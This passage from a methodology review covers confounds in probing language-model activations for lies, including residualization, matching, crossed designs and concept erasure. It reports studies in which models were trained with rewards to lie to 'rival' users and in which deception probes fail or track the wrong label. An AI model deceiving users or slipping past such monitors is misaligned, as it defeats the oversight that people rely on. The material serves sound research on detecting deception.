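Within-class slopes can also worsen the collider bias that arises when length is a common effect of lying and something else. In the earlier example of an activation that encodes only topic difficulty, regressing out length with the pooled slope of 0.5 created a correlation of −0.29 with lying. The within-class slope is steeper, at 0.67, because lying no longer contributes to the variation in length, and using it strengthens the correlation to −0.38.

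### Covariates measured with error

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows the covariate exactly. This is realistic for token counts and source dataset names, but much less so for topic, difficulty or tone, whose labels usually come from annotators or another classifier.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Both rose with temperature, and neither affected the other. Their correlation was 0.49, and adjusting for the recorded temperature brought it to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a highly significant correlation of 0.33. A reliability of 0.4 means that 40% of the variance in the ratings reflected real differences and 60% was noise. In 10,000 repetitions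 of the simulation, a spurious correlation remained after this adjustment 92% of the time.

Random error in measuring Z flattens the slope used for residualization. If the activation encodes only the covariate and the measurement has a reliability of 0.8, the pooled slope is 0.8 of its true value, and a fifth of the covariate's effect remains in the residual. The within-class slope leaves more of the effect because the covariate varies less inside a class than across the whole dataset, while the measurement error stays the same size and so makes up a larger share of the variance. With a correlation of 0.6 between target and covariate, 28% of the effect remains.

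More data doesn't help, because a larger sample gives the test more power to detect whatever the adjustment left behind. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard test would wrongly indicate that a variable makes its own contribution when the covariate explains everything. The rate should be 5%. With 300 observations, correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.8, it was 9%. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, it was 25% at the same reliability and 76% at a reliability of 0.4. The rate usually peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, since a very noisy measurement hides all associations and a very good one leaves little behind. Probing datasets often contain thousands of texts, so a small but statistically significant signal that survives correction for an annotated covariate proves little. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include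 the measurement error explicitly and let a researcher work out how reliable the covariate would have to be for the conclusion to hold.

Regressing out a noisy topic label that overlaps with the target can leave part of the topic in the activations and also remove part of the target. These two errors push the probe's accuracy in opposite directions, so accuracy may barely change even when both are large.

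### Inside and outside the cross-validation folds

Researchers usually estimate a probe's accuracy by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, called folds, train the probe on all but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been tested. They have to fit the regression on the covariate within each training portion, because Snoek and colleagues got the below-chance scores described earlier when they regressed out brain size before splitting the data.

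The scans came from 122 women and 95 men. Gender and brain size correlate at about 0.63. Prediction scores reached about 0.85 without correction and about 0.70 with regression within the training folds.

Fitting the regression on all the data makes each feature's correlation with brain size exactly zero across the whole dataset, which brings its correlation with gender closer to zero than chance alone would. If a feature is higher for women in the training folds, it then tends to be lower for women in the held-out fold, so the classifier learns a pattern that is reversed in the test data. Snoek and colleagues reproduced this with simulated noise features. Accuracy fell further as the correlation between covariate and target rose and as they added features, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation. When they fitted the regression within the folds, accuracy stayed at 50% throughout.

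Snoek and colleagues suspect that regressing confounds out of the whole dataset, rather than within each cross-validation fold, has already misled people. In 2013, Todd and colleagues decoded from brain activity which of two rules a person was following, but in many brain areas they could no longer do so after regressing out reaction time across the whole dataset. A year later, Woolgar and colleagues handled reaction time differently and found widespread decoding. The published version of the study by Snoek and colleagues concludes that regression within the folds is the only tested method that appears to control for confounds properly. *Family lexicon*, which uses language models to predict brain responses to the names of familiar people and places, removes the effect of name length this way.

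Fitting the regression within the folds does not correct for the overlap between covariate and target. Because brain size and gender have a correlation of 0.63, residualization shrinks the gender gap by 40% in any brain region that differs between men and women for reasons unrelated to brain size. Snoek and colleagues interpret the score of 0.70 as what local differences in brain structure can predict by themselves. By the algebra above, 0.70 could be an underestimate, because part of the drop from 0.85 may be a loss of local signal.

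### Residuals that reveal the covariate

A correct regression, fitted within the folds, can still make the covariate easier to decode from the features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) call this effect confound-leakage in *Confound-leakage*. They regressed the target itself, the strongest possible covariate, out of the features in ten standard datasets, which should leave nothing to predict with. The performance of logistic regression, a linear method, fell. But random forests, which combine many decision trees, improved on seven of the ten datasets, single decision trees on eight, small neural networks on seven, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five.

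In one dataset, Hamdan and colleagues used a small decision tree to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit. The tree scored an AUC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 on the residuals left after regressing out the target, although the residuals typically correlated at 0.99 with the originals. To test whether the regression had uncovered a hidden signal, they first shuffled each feature across customers, which destroys any real relation to the target. The AUC was 0.48 on the shuffled features and 0.99 after they regressed the target out of them, so the information can only have come from the regression.

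Regressing out a covariate can leak information about it into a feature because the residual is a function of the covariate. Take a feature that is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.49 in one covariate group and 0.51 in the other. Subtracting the group averages turns the zeros into −0.49 or −0.51 and the ones into 0.51 or 0.49. Each of these four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree can identify the group from a difference of 0.02. When Hamdan and colleagues balanced a binary feature perfectly between the groups, there was no leakage, but swapping two of its values in each fold raised the AUC to 1. Rounding has a similar effect. In a simulation with a random target, a continuous feature predicted nothing before or after the correction, but when they rounded it to one decimal place before residualizing, it explained 70% of the target's variance.

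Subtracting each group's average can also leave the source detectable when a feature is skewed or multi-peaked, because it can shift one group's values into a gap in the other group's distribution. In the worked case above, with little noise, the residuals cluster at 0.2 and −0.8 for role-play and at 0.8 and −0.2 for trivia. A classifier that can pick out separate intervals will then identify the source almost every time, whereas the original activation allowed only 80% accuracy.

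Leakage can occur even when the covariate is only partly correlated with the target. Hamdan and colleagues saw signs of it in five of the ten datasets when they used simulated covariates whose correlation with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. They also tested the diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, which might have been mistaken for a real improvement in diagnosis. With the depression score as the only covariate, the AUC was 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when they shuffled the features beforehand. When they fitted the regression on healthy participants only, as Dukart and colleagues proposed, the AUC for shuffled features still rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

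*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a milder case, in which removing sex, age and education slightly improved models that predicted scores on a cognitive test from speech. The study attributes this to leakage. Some improvements may be genuine, because a covariate can add noise that hides the target. Shuffling doesn't always distinguish the two. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the leak depended on how the feature and the covariate varied together, and it appeared only when they shuffled within each covariate group.

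Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, though they do not rule it out. Most probes are linear, so they have some protection. Activations often have properties that raise the risk for nonlinear probes. They have thousands of features, and in the simulations leakage grew with the number of features. Researchers also often work with sparse features, which are exactly zero for most texts. Residualizing such a feature on source replaces all those zeros with one value for role-play and another for trivia.

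## Do matched controls avoid the problem?

Matching doesn't use a fitted slope, so it avoids the errors that come from fitting one. A researcher who compares each lie with an honest answer of the same length needn't assume that length affects the activations linearly. The researcher also subtracts nothing, so the covariate can't leak into residuals. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) describes the aim as getting as close as possible to a randomized experiment by choosing treated and control groups with similar covariate distributions. But unlike randomization, matching doesn't balance unmeasured variables on average.

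Matching on length makes the same causal assumption as adjusting for length in a regression. Both compare lies with honest answers at a fixed length, so if length is a mediator, both leave out part of lying's effect.

Researchers can match by selection, keeping only the existing examples that can be paired on the covariates, or by construction, writing or editing examples until the covariates match. To construct a match, they might pad the shorter text with filler, write minimal pairs that differ in a single word or fact, or ask someone to rewrite a text just enough to change its label.

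### Meehl's argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case against matching by selection in *Nuisance Variables and the Ex Post Facto Design* (1970). An ex post facto design compares groups that the researcher did not assign, such as people who finished high school and people who dropped out. Meehl starts from the premise that people do not get their values on a nuisance variable at random, and that whatever causes those values usually affects other things too.

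Matching groups on one variable can unmatch them on another, which Meehl called systematic unmatching. Suppose a researcher matches graduates and dropouts on family income. Most children of rich families graduate, so a rich dropout probably left for a reason other than money, such as illness or a dislike of school. A poor graduate may have been unusually determined. The matched groups have equal incomes, but they may differ more in health and determination than the unmatched groups did.

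To see how severe this can get, suppose that in the lie data, half of the 500 lies and half of the 500 honest answers concern hard topics, and that lying and difficulty each add 30 tokens to an answer.

| Answers | Number | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, easy topic | 250 | 15 |
| Honest, hard topic | 250 | 45 |
| Lie, easy topic | 250 | 45 |
| Lie, hard topic | 250 | 75 |

Honest answers average 30 tokens and lies average 60, as before, and difficulty is unrelated to lying. The two groups overlap only at 45 tokens, so every matched pair consists of a lie about an easy topic and an honest answer about a hard one. A number in the activation that encodes only difficulty therefore separates lies from honest answers perfectly in the matched data, although it was useless for detecting lies in the full data. Regressing out length created the same kind of false signal in an earlier calculation,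 and Meehl aimed his argument at statistical adjustment as well as matching. Matching on difficulty too would not help here, because no lie has the same length and difficulty as an honest answer.

Matching by selection also leaves an unrepresentative subset. Matching the original invented data on source keeps 100 lies from each dataset, so the trivia share of the lies rises from 20% to 50%. If lying raises the score by 1 in role-play answers and by 0.5 in trivia answers, the average effect is 0.9 over all the lies but 0.75 over the matched ones. Here the researcher can correct the estimate by giving each role-play pair four times the weight of a trivia pair. But weighting can't recover lies that had no possible match, such as the 75-token lies in the table.

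Meehl's remaining objection is that matching assumes a causal direction. A researcher who matches patients with schizophrenia and healthy people on occupation assumes that the illness did not affect occupation. But schizophrenia can cause people to lose their jobs, and a patient who has kept a demanding job may have a milder form of it. Matching then compares healthy people with the least affected patients. The researcher cannot detect this from the matched data and needs other evidence about what determines occupation.

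Meehl's argument does not rule out matching. If a covariate is a confounder and no other cause of the outcome affects which cases get matched, matching on it gives a correct estimate for the matched cases. But the argument requires the researcher to defend both conditions. Breaugh and Arnold, in *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design*, build on Meehl's argument with simulations, and they think researchers have paid too little attention to systematic unmatching and to how far matched results generalize. They add a problem caused by measurement error, which they call regression toward different means.

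### Overmatching in medicine

Epidemiologists call it overmatching when a study matches on so many variables, or such closely related ones, that it obscures the effect under study. A well-known case comes from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in northwest England. In *Cancer mortality and morbidity among workers at the Sellafield plant*, Douglas, Omar and Smith (1994) followed all 14,282 people who worked there between 1947 and 1975. With longer follow-up, McGeoghegan and Binks later estimated in *Leukaemia and low dose radiation* that each sievert of external radiation raised Sellafield radiation workers' risk of dying from leukaemia by 7.99 times the baseline risk (90% confidence interval 1.50 to 29.5), or by 80% at a dose of 0.1 sieverts. This estimate excludes one type of leukaemia that radiation does not cause, and it was lower than the one Douglas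 and colleagues had reported.

Marsh, Hutton and Binks (2002), in *Removal of radiation dose response effects*, describe a case-control study of BNFL workers that was meant to clarify these cohort findings but contradicted them. A case-control study compares the past exposure of people who have a disease with that of similar people who do not. After examining how the matching factors related to dose, Marsh and colleagues suggested that overmatching was a cause of the contradiction.

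Figures from McGeoghegan and Binks illustrate how matching could have this effect. The average radiation worker received 7.65 millisieverts a year at Sellafield and 1.23 at the company's Capenhurst plant, and doses fell over the decades. Two people who joined the same plant at about the same time will therefore tend to have similar radiation histories. If a study pairs them, there is little difference in dose left to explain why one of them developed leukaemia.

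Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose 90% of the variance in recorded doses is real and 10% is noise. If the matching factors account for nine-tenths of the real variance, the variance left within matched sets is 9 parts real to 10 parts noise. An estimate from those differences will be about 47% of the true effect, compared with 90% before matching. McGeoghegan and Binks found that allowing for errors in the dose records raised their unmatched estimates by 14% to 20%. Matching texts closely on wording carries the same risk for a probe, since the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

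Matching can also bias case-control studies, because the researcher selects people by outcome. Choosing controls who resemble the cases on a variable related to exposure makes their exposure more similar as well, so an analysis that ignores the pairing will usually underestimate the effect. Most probing studies avoid this bias because they select texts by the target and then measure activations. It can arise when a researcher starts from the activations, for instance by collecting the texts that most strongly activate some feature, matching them on length with texts that don't strongly activate it, and counting the lies in each group.

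Psychologists have a similar dispute about IQ. Children with neurodevelopmental disorders often have lower IQ scores than other children, and many studies of their memory or attention match the groups on IQ or adjust for it. *Why IQ Is Not a Covariate in Cognitive Studies of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Dennis, Francis and colleagues, 2009) argues that this is generally unjustified. The disorder itself affects IQ, so a lower score is part of the outcome, and according to the paper, controlling for IQ has produced overcorrected and counterintuitive findings.

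Here is an invented example of how both could happen. Suppose a disorder lowers IQ by 15 points, which is one standard deviation, and memory scores by 0.8 standard deviations, and that IQ and memory correlate at 0.6 within each group. If a child with the disorder has the same IQ as a healthy child, their IQ is one standard deviation higher relative to their own group's average than the healthy child's is. Their expected memory score is therefore 0.6 standard deviations higher relative to their group's average. This leaves a memory deficit of only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 standard deviations between the matched groups. If the disorder had lowered memory by 0.4 standard deviations instead, the matched children with the disorder would appear to have better memories than the healthy ones, by 0.2 standard deviations.

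Some researchers match on IQ to find out whether a memory problem goes beyond what general ability would predict. That is a reasonable question about a direct effect, but answering it requires the extra assumption that no hidden variable affects both IQ and memory.

IQ matching also illustrates Breaugh and Arnold's point about different means. Suppose children with the disorder average 85, healthy children average 100, and the test has a reliability of 0.9. A researcher picks children from both groups who scored 92.5. Those with the disorder scored above their group's average partly through good luck, and the healthy children scored below theirs partly through bad luck. On a second test they would average 91.75 and 93.25, so the groups weren't quite matched. The same would happen to lies and honest answers matched on an annotator's noisy rating of difficulty.

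### Padding and rewriting

Much of Meehl's argument doesn't apply to matching by construction. When a researcher sets the length of each text, no hidden cause determines it, and the researcher doesn't have to discard texts that lack a match. But the editing can introduce a new difference between the groups or change the target.

The padding test described earlier matched prompt lengths by construction. Nyoma put repeated "Note:" tokens at the start of plain questions to make them as long as the role-play lie prompts. The deception measure was residual rank, which depends on length for purely mathematical reasons. To calculate it, Nyoma arranges a prompt's activations in a table with one row per token and computes the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies along each of its main directions. Residual rank is the share of their total that remains after leaving out the eight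 largest. A longer prompt adds rows, which can vary in new directions.

| Honest prompts | Residual rank, honest | Residual rank, lie | Ratio | Lie higher | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpadded | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.489 | 20 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Padded to equal length | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.326 | 20 of 20 | 1.000 |

Nyoma concludes that the gap is due to deception and not length. The AUC only partly supports this, because it was already at its maximum and could stay there even though padding shrank the gap by about a quarter, from 0.078 to 0.059. The remaining three-quarters can't come from the number of tokens, but it could come from their variety, since role-play instructions contain many different words, while a repeated "Note:" adds rows that are largely alike. Varied filler, or a role-play prompt of the same length that asks for the correct answer, would test this.

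Another experiment by Nyoma comes closer to such a control. Instead of supplying a false answer, the prompt asked the model to win a bluffing game by making the user believe something false. The comparison prompt asked it to help a teammate and was nearly the same length. Residual rank was higher for the lie in all 24 pairs from one model and all 11 from another. These pairs came from 35 facts. Nyoma kept only those that the model knew and chose to lie about, so Meehl's worry about unrepresentative cases applies. The prompts still differed in whether they asked for deception.

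Padding can also distort a comparison. Nyoma trained probes on one model family and tested them on others. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler, probes still transferred well between the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 models, with AUCs from 0.87 to 0.90. But the AUC for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3's activations, and only honest prompts contained it, so padding had replaced a difference in length with a difference in filler. Nyoma considers the question of length unresolved for Phi-3.

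Counterfactually augmented data consists of matched pairs constructed to differ in the target instead of the covariate. Annotators take a text, such as a negative film review, and change as little as possible to make it positive. The two versions share their topic, length and style, so a classifier trained on both should learn only what makes a review positive. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, investigated why the method had given mixed results on new kinds of text. Annotators change only some of the features that carry the label. The rest are identical across the pair, so the classifier learns to ignore them even if they are real signs of the label. Joshi and He also found that such data can strengthen existing spurious correlations.

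This is a form of overmatching. If a researcher turns true statements into lies by swapping one city's name for another, a probe trained on the pairs may learn to detect wrong names and miss lies of omission. Joshi and He concluded that the edits needed more variety. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) later used a large language model to generate many edits and a second model to filter them. Classifiers trained on the filtered edits were 6 percentage points more accurate on difficult tests of whether one sentence follows from another. More varied edits therefore seem to help, although someone still has to decide which features belong to the target.

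### Perfect aliasing

Selection cannot produce a match when the covariate and the target always take the same value in the data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The model's instructions contain a secret bit. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it, and the model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

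| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Researchers often train a truth probe on cases where the model behaves honestly, which here means the ally rows. In those rows the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Matching would require two ally rows with the same prescribed answer but different true bits, and there are none. In the rival rows the two labels are opposites, so if a probe trained on ally rows has an AUC of a for the truth on rival rows, it must have an AUC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

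Jayabahu trained the Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival trials. This doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, because a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The ally probe's ranking fitted the prescribed answer far better than the truth. But aliasing doesn't determine which of the two a probe will track. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals a constant answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

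Testing on more examples of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity. With Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on new ally trials for one prompt. On rival trials, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Aliasing can also be partial. Many deception probes learn to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. Jayabahu calculates how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" when both instructions are equally common:

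½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 80% under the deceptive one, the labels agree in 87.5% of cases. The other 12.5% are the only cases that can show which label the probe follows. In one control, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value for the bit, so none of them was a lie. Probes could still tell the instructions apart.

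Jayabahu also tried matching by hand and ran into the problem Meehl described. One of the prompts that told Llama to deceive rivals made a newly trained ally probe score below chance on rival trials. To find out whether the wording or the deception was responsible, Jayabahu wrote variants with matched wording. Their probes did not fall below chance, but the change in prompts also reduced how often the model lied to rivals, from 80.5% of trials to between 56% and 59%. The probe scores might suggest that the wording was not responsible, but the lower rate of deception explains them equally well.

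Matching prompts on behaviour left the opposite problem, because probe performance could still differ widely between matched prompts. Two prompts led to nearly identical rates of deception, 80.3% and 80.5%, yet probes newly trained for each had AUCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Some of that difference came from retraining. Across pairs of prompts with similar deception rates, Jayabahu found a median AUC difference of 0.335 with a new probe for each prompt and 0.025 with a single probe for all prompts.

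### Crossed designs

A crossed design includes every combination of target and covariate, ideally in equal numbers. Jayabahu's four rows form a crossed design, because the prescribed answer doesn't predict the true bit when both kinds of user are present. The game also crosses the answer with the letter the model prints. Each prompt gives a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe can't succeed by predicting the next letter. The correlation between the prescribed answer and the letter's alphabetical position stayed between −0.048 and −0.012.

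In the invented lie data, a crossed design would have 125 answers for each of the eight combinations of lie or honest, role-play or trivia, and 30 or 60 tokens. By training and testing a probe on these answers, a researcher could distinguish the explanations that no correction could separate without the crossed design.

| What the activations encode | Accuracy in the original data | Accuracy in the crossed data |
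|---|---|---|
| Lying only | 92% | 92% |
| Length only | 92% | 50% |
| Source only | 80% | 50% |

Each source is equally common among lies and honest answers, so the pooled and within-class slopes are the same and the choice between them also no longer matters. Subtracting each dataset's average no longer removes any of the gap between lies and honest answers.

Crossing can improve a truth probe even when the goal isn't to measure deception. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), cited by Jayabahu, found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes general truth with a component that depends on whether the statement is negated. Adding negated statements separated the two.

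Crossing only helps with the variables the researcher crosses. In the main version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the bit, so a perfect probe might be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. It crosses which queue is longer with whether the rule uses "more" or "fewer", since with only one rule a probe could succeed by detecting the size of a number. In a Gemma model, the probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but it stayed at chance on the worked-out bit through layer 16 before later reaching 1.000. This delay is evidence against simple copying. The comparison between ally-trained and mixed probes also left training set size uncontrolled. The mixed probes had about twice as many examples, 700 against 350, and Jayabahu did not test them with equal numbers.

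Some cells in a crossed design may be impossible to fill. Jayabahu points out that if nobody has yet caught a model lying, its monitor may have no labelled lies to train on. Researchers may also be unable to get a model to lie. Without role-play instructions, one of Nyoma's models gave in to social pressure on only 1 of 27 facts it knew, so lies it wasn't instructed to tell were almost impossible to obtain. Jayabahu tried and failed three times to train models to deceive rivals about a bit they had to work out.

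Where a researcher reads the activations can also rule out a crossed design. Jayabahu's clean test would have kept the prompt fixed while varying whether the model lied. But the probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. The prompt completely determines that activation, so it is the same whether the model goes on to lie or tell the truth. To avoid this, the researcher would have to read the activations later or intervene while the model is writing.

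Other combinations are contradictory. If lying means asserting something the model represents as false, no one can write a lie that the model represents as true, so a researcher can't vary the two independently. Some combinations are possible but strange. A one-word lie about a complicated alibi may be unconvincing, and an honest answer padded to 60 tokens may sound evasive. The more the researcher weakens the natural correlation between length and lying, the less the texts resemble those a detector would be used on.

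## What else disappears when a concept is erased from a model's activations?

Researchers can't always fill every cell of a crossed design, and even when they can, they have to edit a model's activations if they want to change what it computes as it runs. Concept erasure uses labelled examples to calculate an edit that removes a chosen property, called the "concept". In the running example, the concept is a covariate such as source. The edit also changes anything else the model encodes along the same directions, which may include the target.

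### Finding the direction to remove

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear probe to predict the concept, then projects the probe's weight vector out of every activation. A new probe trained on the projected activations often still does better than guessing, because several directions can each predict part of the concept. The researcher removes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

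Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, which encode each word as a list of numbers based on the words it appears with. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, each the difference between a pair such as "woman" and "man", worked less well. It left accuracy at 80.7%, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

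Each round of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) discards a dimension, along with whatever else the model stored there. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) attribute the large number of rounds to the type of probe. Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines, whose direction depends almost entirely on the examples near the edges of the two classes. Mean projection removes the direction from one class average to the other, which depends on every example. One projection was enough for gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15.

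INLP's extra projections had side effects unrelated to gender. INLP had appeared to improve the word vectors, because their agreement with human judgments of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean projection left that agreement at 0.373, but when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed it with random projections, the agreement rose as much as it had with INLP.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also trains no probe. SAL computes the covariance between each number in the activation and each concept label, then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that covary most with the labels and removes them. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that SAL is equivalent to mean projection for a concept with two classes. On GloVe vectors, SAL reduced the accuracy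 of linear gender classification to 50.2% and changed agreement with human similarity judgments by at most 0.02.

### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues called a set of vectors linearly guarded if no linear classifier can use them to predict the concept better than by guessing the most common class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) restated this in terms of how much information a family of predictors can extract from the activations. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced LEACE in 2023, judge predictors by loss, the penalty minimized in training, rather than by accuracy. By their definition, activations are linearly guarded exactly when their average is the same for every class, or equivalently, when they have zero covariance with the concept.

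The link between the last two is a short calculation. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a note from the research group that developed the method, derives

Cov(X, Z_j) = Var(Z_j) × δ_j

where X is the activation, Z_j is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else, and δ_j is the average activation in class j minus the average outside it. As long as some but not all examples belong to the class, Var(Z_j) is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

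If the average activation is the same in every class, so is the average output of a linear predictor. Squared error and log loss are both convex, so the loss at the average output is never higher than the average loss. Replacing every output with that average therefore gives a constant predictor whose loss in each class is the same or lower, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant. If the class averages differ, a predictor can beat the best constant by adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference.

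The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy isn't convex. Suppose a dataset of trivia answers and a dataset of role-play answers are the same size. Along some direction, all the trivia answers sit at 0, while 90% of the role-play answers sit at −1 and 10% at 9. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 correctly identifies the source of 95% of the answers. Haghighatkhah and colleagues knew that a few outliers can distort the results of a method based on averages. They also proposed a version based on a multidimensional median, which has a worst-case guarantee, but it takes so much computation in high dimensions that they recommend mean projection in practice.

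### LEACE

Many edits achieve linear guardedness, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that achieves it with the smallest average squared change:

x′ = x − M⁺PM(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. M is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the concept, and M⁺ reverses the whitening. The researcher whitens the activation, picks out the part along the concept directions, converts that part back to the original units, and subtracts it from the original activation.

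For a concept with two classes, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − δ(ẑ − z̄) / R²

where δ is the difference between the class averages, ẑ is a linear regression's prediction of the concept from the activation, z̄ is the concept's average, and R² is the share of the concept's variance that the regression explains. LEACE therefore moves each activation along the difference between the class averages, by an amount that depends on how strongly the activation suggests one class or the other.

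If the researcher already knows the label z, it can replace the guess:

x′ = x − δ(z − z̄)

This edit takes the residual from regressing the activation on the concept and adds a constant to restore the original average. EleutherAI proves that no other edit that achieves zero covariance with the concept changes the activations less, even when the concept has more than two classes. Residualization is therefore a form of concept erasure, so the earlier results about residualization apply here.

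Using the labels also creates the kind of leak that Hamdan and colleagues found in residuals. In preliminary experiments by EleutherAI, neural networks trained from scratch on these residuals often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the concept, because its edit depends only on the activation.

Activation steering is a common technique for controlling language models. To suppress a behaviour, researchers often subtract the part of each activation that lies along a difference between class averages. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is equivalent to LEACE when the activations are already whitened. When they aren't, steering generally disturbs them more than LEACE would. The paper also extends the method from erasing a concept to swapping it for its opposite, by subtracting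 twice as much.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each activation in the invented lie data has two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, plus noise. The second, x₂, is 1 for role-play and 0 for trivia, plus separate noise of the same size. As before, lying and source have a correlation of 0.6, and the noise limits a probe on x₁ alone to 92% accuracy. Although the model stores the two properties separately, deleting x₂ doesn't fully erase source, because x₁ still predicts source through its correlation with lying.

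But x₁ also predicts source. Most lies come from role-play, so someone who sees only x₁ can guess the source correctly 75% of the time. The covariance with source is 0.15 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, so a weighted sum a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ has zero covariance with source only if 0.15a₁ + 0.25a₂ = 0. The only linear feature that can remain after erasure is therefore x₁ − 0.6x₂, up to scaling. Its average is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52 for lies and 0 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.12 for honest answers, a gap of 0.64, compared with 1 for x₁. It also contains the noise from both x₁ and x₂.

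| Edit | What remains | Accuracy of a new lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ and x₂ | 93% |
| Delete x₂ (does not achieve guardedness) | x₁ | 92% |
| Subtract the regression on source labels | x₁ − 0.6 × source, x₂ − source | 77% |
| LEACE, mean projection or SAL | x₁ − 0.6x₂ | 74% |
| INLP | Nothing | 50% |

INLP does worst because its first probe doesn't point along the difference between the averages. A least-squares probe for source gives x₂ about four times the weight of x₁. Projecting out that direction leaves x₁ − 0.27x₂, which still predicts source with 68% accuracy. INLP therefore runs a second round and removes the only dimension left.

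LEACE and mean projection leave the same feature but place it along different directions. The first coordinate becomes 0.86(x₁ − 0.6x₂) after LEACE and 0.74(x₁ − 0.6x₂) after mean projection. The difference affects the model's later layers, whose weights fit the original layout. A retrained probe can rescale its weights to compensate. LEACE moves the activations the least, but it doesn't necessarily preserve more of the target than another edit that achieves guardedness by removing the same number of dimensions.

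The surviving feature still differs by source within each class, as He and colleagues' theorem requires. It averages 0.4 for role-play lies and 1 for trivia lies. When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they noted that vectors that reveal nothing about gender across a whole dataset may still reveal it among nurses. In their later experiments they therefore trained each INLP probe on people from a single randomly chosen profession. The equivalent here is to train the source probes only on lies or only on honest answers. In a large enough sample, such a probe uses only x₂, so INLP deletes x₂ and stops. As with the within-class slope in regression, this keeps all of x₁ but leaves source predictable through its correlation with lying.

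### Concept probes that use the target

INLP also depends on its probes finding only the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can fail even in very favourable conditions. They assume that the activation stores the concept and the target in separate numbers, and that a probe can predict the concept with 100% accuracy from the concept's numbers alone, so using the target adds no accuracy. But many probes also maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest examples. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution if it trains for long enough on perfectly separable data. If the target happens to predict the concept among the examples nearest the boundary, the probe with the widest margin gives the target some weight.

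For example, suppose the concept is length and each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers. The second is 3 for clearly long answers, −3 for clearly short ones, 1 for borderline long ones and −1 for borderline short ones. All the borderline long answers are lies and all the borderline short ones are honest, but lying and length are otherwise unrelated. A length probe that uses only the second number is always right and has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally is also always right, but its margin is 1.41, the largest possible, because the first number moves the borderline answers further from the boundary.

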